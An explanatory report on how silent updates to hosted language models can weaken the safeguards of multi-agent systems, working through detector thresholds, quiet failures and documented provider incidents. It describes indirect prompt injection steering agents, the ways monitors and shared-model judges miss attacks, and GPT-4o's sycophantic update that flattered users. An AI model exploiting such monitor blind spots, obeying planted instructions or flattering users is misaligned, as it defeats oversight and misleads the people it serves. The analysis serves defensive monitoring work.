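# How silent updates to hosted language models affect the safeguards of multi-agent systems

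## Agent systems built on hosted models, and the safeguards that watch them

A multi-agent system built on language models is a group of software agents that work on a shared task, exchanging messages and calling tools such as a web search or an order form. Each agent uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it is given, to choose its next step. Many of these systems use hosted models, which run on a provider's machines. Customers reach them through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The provider can therefore change what runs on those machines without any change to the customer's code or the model name in it.

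A silent update can affect safety by changing what the agents do or by undermining safeguards, the components that watch the agents and flag, block or isolate harmful or faulty behaviour. Many safeguards compare new behaviour with a record of earlier behaviour, which the old model produced. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have measured a multi-agent safeguard before and after a real, unannounced change of model. The evidence is mostly indirect and comes from incidents that providers have recorded, experiments in which researchers deliberately swapped the model, and experience with other kinds of detector.

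### One request through a three-agent system

Suppose a small manufacturer lets three agents handle its routine purchases. A planner splits each request into steps, a researcher looks things up on the web, and an executor fills in the order form and sends emails. Each agent consists of instructions, a list of tools, and a loop that sends text to an endpoint (the API address plus the model name) and carries out what comes back. All three use the same endpoint.

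An employee asks for 2,000 cardboard boxes of a certain size for under 1,500 euros. The planner's loop sends the request to the model, together with the planner's instructions, and receives a short plan. The researcher then makes three model calls, one each to write a search query, pick three suppliers' pages to open, and turn those pages into a price comparison. The planner calls the model again with the comparison and chooses a supplier. The executor makes three more calls to fill in the form, write a confirmation email and report that it has finished. In total, the request takes eight model calls and six tool uses.

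The system logs all of this. The logging scheme in *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026), designed for monitoring multi-agent systems, would suit the manufacturer well. It records when the application and each agent start and finish, along with any errors. It also records every model call with its text, duration and number of tokens (the word fragments in which models count text), and every tool call with its input and output. The manufacturer's detector reads this log as it grows and can hold back the order form if the run looks wrong.

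A supplier's page could contain planted text that the model takes for an instruction, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. Solomon and colleagues staged one by setting up a web server whose pages lured an agent into repeatedly following deceptive links. In the manufacturer's log, such an attack would probably appear as a long string of page visits where there are normally three.

### What lies behind a model name

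The manufacturer's developers see only the model name. Each of the eight calls passes through several layers on the provider's side before text comes back, and a version name specifies some of these layers more fully than others.

A pinned version, or snapshot, is a model name that always refers to the same release. In older models, a date in the name usually indicates a snapshot. For example, `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` is a snapshot, while `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias that points to whichever dated snapshot of that version is newest. Newer snapshots don't always have dates. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Model IDs and versioning*, Claude model names from the 4.6 generation onwards have no date but still refer to a single fixed snapshot. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, the documentation page for one of its 2026 models, also lists an undated snapshot, `gpt-5.6-sol`, and a shorter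 alias that points to it.

Anthropic commits not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing snapshot name, but says that the surrounding infrastructure can change and that such changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. OpenAI makes a broader and vaguer promise. It says a snapshot lets customers "lock in a specific version of the model" so that performance and behaviour stay consistent, but does not list which parts of the system stay fixed.

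| Layer | What it does | Under a pinned name |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, learned in training, that turn an input into probabilities for the next token | Fixed at Anthropic; at OpenAI too, on any natural reading of "version of the model" |
| Hidden instructions | Text that a provider may place ahead of the customer's own | Neither company names them |
| Default reasoning effort | How much working the model produces before its answer when the customer sets no level | Neither company names it |
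| Safety filters | Separate classifiers that check requests or answers and can stop them | Can change at Anthropic |
| Routing | Software that decides which machine, and sometimes which model, handles a request | Can change at Anthropic |
| Numerical precision | How many bits store each weight and each intermediate result | Neither company names it |
| Serving software | Programs that group requests, run the model and choose each token from the probabilities | Can change at Anthropic, which names the sampling logic |

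The unnamed layers, hidden instructions and default effort, may well be part of Anthropic's "configuration", but the company does not define the word there. The default effort for GPT-5.6 Sol is "medium", one of six levels, and a developer who never sets the level gets whatever the default is at the time. The public evidence on hidden instructions is poor. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user asks for a dated GPT-5 snapshot and accepts that any instructions inserted before the first user message can stay secret, as long as behaviour does not change. The post shows what one customer assumed about the service but is little evidence of how OpenAI runs it.

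When OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model in June 2025, the cut raised the question of whether the company had quantized the model, which means storing its weights in fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, denied this in a comment quoted by Willison (2025). He wrote that the weights were the same and that OpenAI would give a changed model a new name, because silent changes would annoy API customers. He made one explicit exception for `chatgpt-4o-latest`, a name that OpenAI intended to point to different versions over time. His comment is more specific than the documentation, but it is still a company's account of its own service.

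Safety filters and routing can change a model's answer without any change to its weights. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that classifiers on several Claude models can decline a request. The refusal arrives as a normal response with a special stop reason, not as an error, so an agent's loop has to recognise it. Anthropic runs these classifiers on every request to its Fable 5 and 5.1 models and has kept revising the safeguards since it launched Fable 5. In the company's own apps, a blocked request can pass automatically to another Claude model, but Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* states that API customers have to opt in to this switching.

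OpenAI has similarly rerouted some requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as a precaution against misuse, according to its page *Cyber Safety*. When OpenAI wrote the page, only an alpha version of its command-line tool showed users a notice when this happened, and notices in other clients were due within days. OpenAI may also temporarily limit API customers' access to certain models while it reviews suspicious activity, according to its page *Cybersecurity checks*. OpenAI also says that additional safety checks can make some requests take longer. The manufacturer's log would record that delay as a slow model call.

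### What counts as a silent update

A silent update is a change to the model, its settings or its serving software that the provider does not tell users about and that leaves the model name unchanged. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes the same thing from the customer's side, with providers updating weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure while the endpoint stays the same. An update is still silent if the provider has only warned that infrastructure may change, because users do not know when a particular change has happened.

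A customer who uses a moving alias has accepted that the model will change at some point, but may not learn when. The change is silent only if the provider doesn't announce the new snapshot, in which case the customer is in much the same position as with any other unannounced change.

When a provider announces a replacement, the customer gets a date and usually a new model name. Under OpenAI's *Deprecations* policy, the company gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months for specialised variants, but it may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. On 11 June 2026, for example, OpenAI told developers that `gpt-5-2025-08-07` would shut down on 11 December and recommended `gpt-5.6-sol` in its place. The replacement may disrupt a detector as much as a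 silent update would, but the manufacturer has half a year to collect new logs.

Some changes meet only half of the definition of a silent update. In August 2026 OpenAI changed GPT‑5.6 Sol to give more focused answers and kept the name, but it announced the change in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). Only the Chat part of ChatGPT got the new version, while OpenAI's Work and Codex products kept the old one, so for a time one name covered two versions of the model.

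Customers can also change the logs themselves. If the manufacturer's developers rewrite the planner's instructions or give the researcher a different search tool, the logs will look different even though the provider has done nothing. Solomon and colleagues discuss tool replacements and reworded tasks as changes a detector may have to handle. A careful team can date these changes from its own records, but those records won't show when the provider made a change.

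Finally, agents' behaviour can change during one long conversation even if the model stays the same. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) warns that when agents pass a task round in a fixed cycle, small errors can accumulate and the logic can drift over many rounds. Starting a new conversation with an empty memory should fix this, whereas a silent update affects new conversations too. The two problems are harder to tell apart when agents keep a shared memory between runs, because an old mistake can then return in a conversation that looks new.

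Drift is a broader term for any change over time in the distribution of behaviour that a detector monitors, whatever its cause. The cause may be hard to establish from outside because, as Chishti and colleagues point out, altered weights, new safety policies, a different serving system and the ordinary randomness of generation can all produce the same symptom. Anthropic advises customers that an infrastructure update is the most likely explanation for an unexpected difference in a pinned Claude model's behaviour. This guidance is useful if the snapshot really is fixed, which customers have to take largely on trust.

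### Four families of safeguard

Safeguards differ in the baseline they use for normal behavior and in how much they themselves depend on a hosted model. Many products combine several of the approaches below.

**Fixed rules and permissions** involve no learning. The manufacturer might let the executor but not the researcher use the order form, or cap every order at 1,500 euros. The safeguard compares behaviour against a written policy, which is its baseline in a loose sense. A program can check a tool name or a price without calling any model, so this part of the safeguard can run entirely on the customer's machines. He and colleagues propose recording which tools each agent may use and which agents may call each tool, and note that such permissions often go unenforced in practice. Solomon and colleagues briefly survey other rule-based systems that also inspect an agent's written reasoning.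 Judging prose against a policy is harder than looking up a tool name, so a designer may well use a language model for it.

**A language model as judge** reads what the agents wrote and did, and gives a verdict. Its baseline depends on both the description of harm in its prompt and how the judging model interprets that description. The judge itself often runs on a hosted model. In one comparison, Solomon and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge agents that ran on the smaller GPT-4o mini. Either model could change without the other. Using one endpoint for both would not remove the problem, because a single update could then change the agents and their judge together.

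**Detectors fitted to execution logs** are trained on recorded runs to recognize normal behavior. For each application, *LumiMAS* simulated more than 2,000 harmless runs and trained a small neural network to compress and reconstruct their features, such as duration, token counts and the meaning of the agents' text. Runs that the network reconstructs badly are treated as suspicious. The baseline is the trained network and the threshold for raising an alarm. The network and the text encoder can run locally, so no provider can change them remotely, but their input comes from agents whose outputs depend on the hosted model. In a second stage, a language model classifies flagged runs and can dismiss an alarm as benign. If that model is also hosted, its provider can change part of the safeguard itself.

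**Detectors fitted to the message graph** examine which parts of the system communicate with each other. The nodes of the graph are agents, and in some designs tools, and the edges are the messages and calls between them. In the manufacturer's normal graph, the planner writes to both other agents and the researcher visits three pages. A fitted detector would learn the usual shape of the graph from past runs, perhaps along with the content of each message, and use this as its baseline. The fitted part can run locally, although a design that encodes the messages with a hosted service would also depend on that service. The monitor that He and colleagues describe also builds a graph of each run, but it is closer to a judge because a language model then examines the graph using security policies.

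### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most learned detectors reduce a run to a score, a number that rises as the run looks more suspicious. In *LumiMAS* the score is the reconstruction error, the gap between the run's features and the network's reconstruction of them. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, which someone has to choose, normally using recorded runs.

Two rates measure how well the chosen threshold works. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that the detector flags, and recall is the share of harmful runs that it flags. Suppose the manufacturer has 1,000 harmless runs and 10 harmful ones in a month. If the detector flags 40 of the harmless runs and 8 of the harmful ones, its false-positive rate is 4% and its recall is 80%. Even so, only 8 of the 48 alarms are real, because harmless runs are so much more common. Raising the threshold would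 reduce false alarms but could miss more attacks.

The mix of runs used to set the threshold therefore matters. Solomon and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the F1 score, which combines recall and precision (the share of alarms that are correct), on 200 logs, half of them harmful. Harmful runs are presumably much rarer in a working business, so a threshold chosen on that set may produce more false alarms than staff can deal with.

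Permission rules and judges make the same two kinds of error, measured by the same rates, but they may not give a score with an adjustable cut-off. A permission rule checks only whether a tool is on the permitted list. A judge that answers only "harmful" or "harmless" has its cut-off inside the model, and the manufacturer can shift it only indirectly, by rewording the prompt or choosing another judge.

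## How a change of model can upset both the agents and the detector

Suppose the provider updates the model behind the manufacturer's endpoint overnight without telling anyone. The next morning, all three agents run on the new model, but the detector's threshold is still based on runs of the old one. The manufacturer's figures in the examples are invented to illustrate the mechanism.

### How a change spreads from agent to agent

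A change in one agent's output reaches the next agent as input. The researcher might send the planner its price comparison as JSON, a text format with strict punctuation. If the new model adds a friendly sentence before the JSON, the planner's code may fail to read it, or the planner may receive an empty table and choose a supplier anyway. The new model might also refuse to fill in a form that the old one accepted, give a tool a date in the wrong format, or write twice as much, leaving less room in the next agent's prompt.

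Chishti and colleagues saw several changes of this sort when they gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models. Some models added explanations where the prompt asked for code only, one wrapped its output in extra metadata, and one wrote JavaScript instead of Python. The researchers ran the test by hand and compared named versions, so it provides examples of what can change but little evidence of how often silent updates cause such changes.

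*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists 193 threats in nine categories, including several that concern updates. For example, if a provider changes how its model calls tools, agents on different models may use the same tool differently. During a gradual rollout, some agents may run the new version while others still run the old one, a combination that nobody has tested. When several agents share a model, an update can invalidate earlier security tests of all of them.

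The catalogue is useful as a checklist, but it does not show how often any threat occurs. A generative model proposed about 1,700 candidate threats, and a certified practitioner reviewed them for plausibility. Nguyen and colleagues then scored how well 16 security frameworks cover the threats. Non-determinism, the category that includes model updates, has the lowest average score.

A small rise in the error rate per call can greatly increase the share of runs that contain an error. Suppose the old model produces malformed output in 1% of calls and the new one in 3%. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one malformed output in ten calls is 1 − (1 − p)^10, where p is the chance per call, which is 9.6% for the old model and 26.3% for the new one. A test of single calls would show only a drop from 99% to 97% success.

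Errors in the same run are unlikely to be independent, because every call uses the same model and concerns the same purchase. Suppose the new model produces malformed outputs only when a supplier name contains unusual characters, which happens in 10% of requests, and that 30% of its outputs on those requests are malformed. The average is still 3% per call, but the chance of at least one malformed output in ten calls is now 0.1 × (1 − 0.7^10), or 9.7%. Each affected run contains about three malformed outputs, instead of about one if errors were independent. If all ten calls failed or succeeded together, the chance would be only 3%.

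Correlation therefore makes faulty runs rarer for a given error rate, but makes checking less effective. Suppose the planner checks the researcher's output and misses a mistake only when its own call fails in the same way. With independent errors, both calls fail in 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09%, of cases. When the errors come from the unusual supplier names, both fail in 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.9%, of cases, ten times as often.

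Experiments with planted errors suggest that a problem shared by all agents does much more damage than a problem in one. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted factual errors in questions that require information from several documents. They tested six arrangements of agents on three Qwen models. When every agent that read the shared input received the same error, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. It fell by only about 2 to 4 points when a single agent received the error.

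The arrangement of the agents mattered too. With one model, the shared error cut accuracy from 38% to 8% in a mesh, where agents are densely connected, but only from 34% to 28% in a workflow with rounds of feedback. A silent update, like the shared error, reaches all the agents at once, but Yu and colleagues changed the inputs, not the models. Their shared condition also introduced more errors, so correlation alone cannot explain the gap.

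An early mistake may also disappear before it reaches the order form. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a cascade in which each agent builds on a faulty output and makes it worse. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) allows for errors to shrink or grow, using a ratio that is below one when a chain of agents weakens an error and above one when the chain amplifies it. The 26.3% figure is therefore the chance that a fault occurs somewhere in a run, not the chance that the manufacturer places a bad order.

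### Noisy and quiet failures of a detector

Even if the agents still do their jobs well, the detector may score their runs differently. Suppose the scores of harmless runs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of harmful runs follow one with mean 2.5 and the same standard deviation. With the threshold at 1.645, the detector flags 5% of harmless runs and 80% of harmful ones.

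An update might raise or lower all the scores by 1 while the threshold stays the same. For a system with 1,000 runs a day, ten of them harmful, the results would be as follows.

| | Before the update | All scores rise by 1 | All scores fall by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 5% | 26% | 0.4% |
| Recall | 80% | 97% | 44% |
| False alarms per day | About 50 | About 257 | About 4 |
| Harmful runs caught per day | 8.0 | 9.7 | 4.4 |
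| Harmful runs missed per day | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.6 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 14% | 4% | 52% |

When scores rise, staff face about 267 alarms a day instead of 58. If they have time to check only 60, chosen at random, they will find about two of the ten harmful runs. This failure can do damage, but staff would notice it on the first day.

When scores fall, the detector misses more than half of the attacks. It appears to have improved, because alarms drop to eight or nine a day and more than half of them are real. This failure is more dangerous because nothing prompts anyone to investigate. A team that only responds to alerts may take the drop in alarms as good news, though a second alarm for unusually few alerts would catch a drop this large.

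Whether scores rise or fall after a model change depends on the detector. A network that flags runs it reconstructs badly will probably give unfamiliar behaviour higher scores, so false alarms seem more likely there. Scores could still fall if the new model wrote shorter and more uniform messages. *Recursive Governance* (2026) says that a monitor that compares an agent's reasoning with a recorded normal path can produce either false alarms or "a false sense of coverage" after a model change. It recommends suspending the agent until the team has built a new baseline, but someone must first know that the model has changed.

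A uniform shift is also the easiest kind to repair, since moving the threshold by the same amount restores both rates exactly. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found that real version changes can be less uniform. They used successive versions of three open-weight (publicly downloadable) models to score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, which recalibration can mostly correct. Mistral-Small 3.2 still wrote specific reasons for each proposal but gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and no threshold can separate runs with identical scores.

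Zhang and Yang also distinguish changes that reverse the order of items. If a harmless run used to score below a harmful one and now scores above it, adjusting the scale cannot restore their order, and the team has to score the runs again with a better method. The experiment tested judges of research proposals, so it does not show how often judges of agents' behaviour would fail in these ways.

### Changes that live runs can hide

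A model update can shift the detector's scores for harmless and harmful behaviour differently. It can change the agents' ordinary behaviour, how a successful attack looks, or which attacks succeed. Only a change in ordinary behaviour is reliably visible without labelled examples of attacks.

Suppose the new model makes the researcher open five pages for an ordinary purchase instead of three. Since 99% of runs are harmless, the whole distribution of page visits shifts. The team can see this in its logs without knowing which runs were attacks.

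Suppose ordinary behaviour stays the same, but attacks look different. When planted text misled the old model, it wandered through dozens of pages, whereas the new model carries out the planted instruction in one step. If the average score of harmful runs falls from 2.5 to 1.5, recall falls to 44%, as in the quiet failure. But the false-positive rate stays at 5%, so the daily number of alarms falls only from about 58 to 54. Chance alone typically moves that number by about seven. The average over a month might dip, but a slightly different mix of purchases could cause the same dip.

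An update can also lower a detector's recall by changing which attacks succeed, even if the detector and the attacks themselves stay the same. Suppose the detector catches 95% of successful attacks that use false links and 35% of those that use forged invoices. If three-quarters of successful attacks use links, its overall recall is 80%. If the updated model is less vulnerable to links but more vulnerable to invoices, so that three-quarters of successful attacks now use invoices, recall drops to 50%.

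The reason is easiest to see if the distribution of live runs is written as a weighted sum, where x stands for the features that the detector records:

p(x) = 0.99 × p_harmless(x) + 0.01 × p_harmful(x)

Even if harmful runs come to look completely different, the share of live runs in any range of scores can change by at most one percentage point. The manufacturer could measure recall directly by running a set of labelled attacks against the new model in a safe copy of the system and counting how many of the successful attacks the detector flags.

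Sometimes no amount of unlabelled data will reveal that a new model has made runs harmful. Suppose the detector records page visits, token counts and durations but not email addresses, and the new model starts to send order confirmations to an address that an attacker planted. The features look the same as before, but runs that used to be harmless are now harmful. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) treats this as a mathematical limit rather than an engineering problem. In both of the domains it tested, such a change had no effect on the monitoring measures. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes a partial exception: a monitor may be able to follow changes that pass through visible intermediate stages, though there are no such stages when a provider replaces a model overnight.

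Many visible changes, by contrast, are unimportant. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) points out that detection methods that don't use labels react to any change in the data, whether or not it affects classification, and so produce many false alarms. But *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) observes that a change in the features alone can still increase a detector's errors. If the new model writes longer emails, the manufacturer won't know whether this matters until someone checks a sample of runs.

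### When the agents and the judge share a model

If a language-model judge uses the same endpoint as the agents, a single update can both make attacks more successful and make the judge worse at spotting them.

Suppose attackers make 100 attempts in a month. With the old model, 10 attempts succeed and the judge flags 8 of them. The new model is more likely to follow instructions it finds on web pages, so 20 attempts now succeed. The judge runs on the same model and reads the same pages, so it shares the weakness and again flags only 8. Alarms have not changed, but missed attacks have risen from 2 to 12. A judge on a separate, unchanged model that still caught 80% would have raised 16 alarms, and that doubling would have given the team a reason to investigate.

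Models already share mistakes before any update. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models acting as judges tend to mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same answer. They therefore overstate the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from their own provider or family.

If the judge moves to another provider, its model and the agents' model will rarely change on the same day, but they may still make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), errors stayed correlated across vendors and across two different kinds of judge, and the data could not show why.

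Adding more judges also helps less than one might expect, because their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. They report that the ten judges supplied roughly as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for equally correlated measurements gives the same figure, since 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) is about 3.5. These studies concern the grading of ordinary answers and texts, so the correlation may be higher or lower for judges that look for hijacked agents.

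### Telling an update from new work or an attack

Suppose the team notices that the researcher's average number of page visits has risen from four to five. Before the rise, 80% of purchases were routine and took three visits, while 20% were unusual and took eight. At least three different causes would produce the new average:

- The company starts buying more unusual goods, which now make up 40% of purchases.
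- An update adds one page visit to every purchase.
- An attacker lures 4% of runs into visiting 29 pages each, while the rest still average four.

The average alone is not enough to distinguish these causes. The full distribution helps, because a few very long runs look different from one extra visit in every run. Sorting purchases by type also helps if the team knows which types matter. But a subtle attack may not produce very long runs, and the new purchases may differ from the old ones in ways the categories miss. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) puts silent provider updates and changes in users' inputs in the same class of failure, with the same warning signs, such as changes in the length of outputs and their similarity to earlier ones.

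Testing with fixed inputs rules out some possible causes of a change in results. The manufacturer can save 200 old purchase requests, along with copies of the web pages they need, and rerun them each week in a test system. Neither a new mix of purchases nor an attack on a supplier's live page can affect these tests, so if the results change by more than ordinary randomness, something in the system has changed.

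*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applies this idea to judges. The method keeps a set of items with human labels and has the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. The product under evaluation cannot affect these items, so a change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels indicates that the judge has changed. When Li replaced a Gemini 3.1 Pro judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. After a switch to a stricter judging prompt, it did so in 110 of 120 runs.

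A common alternative did much worse on the same kind of data. It tested for a change after every new observation, each time at the usual 5% significance level, and raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed, because each test was another chance of a false alarm. Li instead used a test that keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often someone checks the results.

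When agents and judge share an endpoint, one update can alter both, but the method would report only the change in the judge. If the alarms for the product and the judge go off close together, the rule gives the verdict "judge", because a changed judge makes the product alarm unreliable. The manufacturer would still have to find out what had happened to its agents. It therefore needs separate fixed inputs for the two: old requests for the agents, with the results checked by ordinary code, and old logs for the judge.

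| Cause | Live runs | Old requests given to the agents | Old logs given to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update to the agents' model | Can change | Can change | Stable if the judge has its own endpoint |
| Update to the judge's model | Verdicts can change | Stable | Can change |
| New mix of purchases | Can change | Stable | Stable |
| Attack on live runs | Can change | Stable | Stable |
| Developers rewrite the planner's instructions | Can change | Can change | Stable |

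Even with fixed inputs, a new mix of purchases and an attack give the same pattern, so staff have to inspect the live runs to tell them apart. The developers' own edits look like an update to the agents' model, so the team still needs its change records to distinguish the two. Fixed inputs also cannot show which part of the provider's service has changed.

A simple way to compare results is to measure the share of a fixed set of requests that end differently after the model changes. *RADE* (2026) proposes this for outcomes such as answering, declining, passing a case to a human or authorising an action. If 14 of the manufacturer's 200 requests now go to a human instead of straight to the order form, the share is 7%. Those 14 requests need inspection, although the change may be an improvement. The measure misses changes within the same outcome, such as when the planner still authorises an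 order but chooses a worse supplier.

The team also needs to know how often an unchanged model gives different results for the same prompt. Chishti and colleagues report that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, which they take as a hint of a silent infrastructure change. But they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, and they ran each prompt only three to five times. If a prompt fails at random one time in five, a single run on each of two days will give a pass followed by a failure 16% of the time, even without an update.

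## Recorded changes in hosted models and their effects

Providers have recorded changes to almost every part of the system behind a model name, from the weights to the software that picks each token. They usually give exact dates but describe the effects vaguely. This section calls a change announced if users could know about it by the time it took effect, and silent if they could not, even if the provider explained it later. A change is partly disclosed if the provider published something about it, but too little for users to tell how it affected them.

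### Faults in routing and serving software

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three separate faults lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August, when routing software sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread requests across machines made the fault worse. It affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in this period had at least one message misrouted.

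The damage was uneven because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server as the message before. At the peak misrouting rate of 16%, independent routing of each call would have put at least one misrouted call in 75% of the manufacturer's eight-call purchases (1 − 0.84^8). If all eight calls in a purchase had gone to the same server, only 16% of purchases would have been affected, but every call in them would have been misrouted. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who bought Claude through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI.

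The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that hardly fitted the text, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic undid the change.

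The third fault came from an attempted repair. To choose a token, the serving software ranks the candidates by probability. Some of the calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so parts of the system could rank different tokens first, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped from the list. Anthropic had noticed the symptom in December 2024 and worked around it. On 26 August 2025 it deployed what it believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding another bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly. For some batch sizes (the number of requests a server handles together), the shortcut returned completely wrong results, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

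Anthropic confirmed that this fault affected Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. In September, Anthropic undid the change and replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which may slightly alter which borderline tokens the model can choose. The company says a few customers may want to adjust their sampling settings as a result. The repaired system was therefore not exactly the one customers had used in July, so a detector's baseline from July might still have been slightly out of date.

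Users began complaining in early August, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback. Its own evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. On 9 September, *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quoted a company statement that a small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests had been affected from 5 August to 4 September. Three days later, the company added on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that one of the faults had also affected Opus 3.

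Anthropic deployed the routing fix on 4 September but completed the rollout only around 16 September on its own platform and Vertex AI, and around 18 September on Bedrock. A team that relied on the dates in the first notice to clean its logs, and so started a new baseline on 5 September, might still have recorded some misrouted calls.

All three faults were silent while they lasted. Anthropic did not know about them when they began, so a promise to notify customers of updates would not have helped. The postmortem gives the share of requests that the routing fault affected but does not measure how much worse the answers were.

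### New weights under an unchanged name

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a deliberate update to GPT-4o, which the company rolled out to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

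OpenAI's tests before release had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released it. By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late that night and began to restore the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, users had the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a different system prompt, and then the old weights again, so a detector fitted to the model's behaviour that weekend would have been out of date by Tuesday.

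OpenAI only partly disclosed the GPT‑4o update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. It did not announce the update proactively because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but the company published no measure of how much more sycophantic the model had become. Its account concerns ChatGPT, so it does not establish that API customers' agents changed too. A more agreeable model could plausibly cause problems in a multi-agent system, where one agent may have to reject another's work.

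DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, has repeatedly changed the model behind an API name and announced the change. According to its changelog, the names `deepseek-chat` and `deepseek-reasoner` moved to a new model, V3.2, in December 2025. By late April 2026, the same names pointed to two modes of V4 Flash. The company later replaced the preview of V4 Flash with a version that had the same architecture and size but new post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. When DeepSeek (2026) released the finished V4 Pro in August, it told customers that model names would not change.

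DeepSeek (2026) announced a bigger switch for September. From 14 September, every request for `deepseek-v4-pro` would go to V4.1 Flash, a smaller model with a new architecture. API users received a notification on 10 September, four days before the planned date, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026). But the rerouting never took effect, because DeepSeek decided to keep V4 Pro running "in response to user demand".

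DeepSeek had justified the plan by arguing that V4.1 Flash was the better model. DeepSeek's own test scores, reproduced in Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026), support this for software work but not for all tasks. V4.1 Flash scored 74.2 on DeepSWE, a programming test, compared with 62.7 for V4 Pro. On HLE, a test of expert knowledge, it scored 36.8 compared with V4 Pro's 42.7 when neither model could use tools. A customer whose agents answered difficult factual questions might have received worse answers under the same model name.

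DeepSeek redirected the old V4 Flash names to V4.1 Flash and announced this when it launched the new model. Applications that still requested `deepseek-v4-flash` then received a model that scored 31.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, compared with 7.0 for the old model.

DeepSeek changed the weights again on 17 October 2026. Everything else about the model, including its architecture and tokenizer, stayed the same, according to vLLM's self-hosting guide, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. Its Terminal-Bench score rose from 31.2 to 42.3, and its outputs became shorter. Yotta Labs, which sells access to DeepSeek models, reports that DeepSeek's own API serves the new weights under the same name and that tasks finish faster.

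The provider reported these scores itself, but before-and-after figures for a change in weights alone are rare. The shorter outputs and faster runs may affect a safeguard more than the higher scores do. A detector such as *LumiMAS* might raise alarms because the agents had improved.

### Settings and instructions around the model

Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 to three changes in the software around the model. Its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* states that the changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, but not the API. The manufacturer's agents call the API from their own code, so they would not have been affected, but agents built with the SDK might have been.

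On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less delay. A message in the product announced and explained the change, and most users kept the new default. But many complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

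The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every later turn. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had taken its earlier steps. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The bug was silent and lasted until 10 April.

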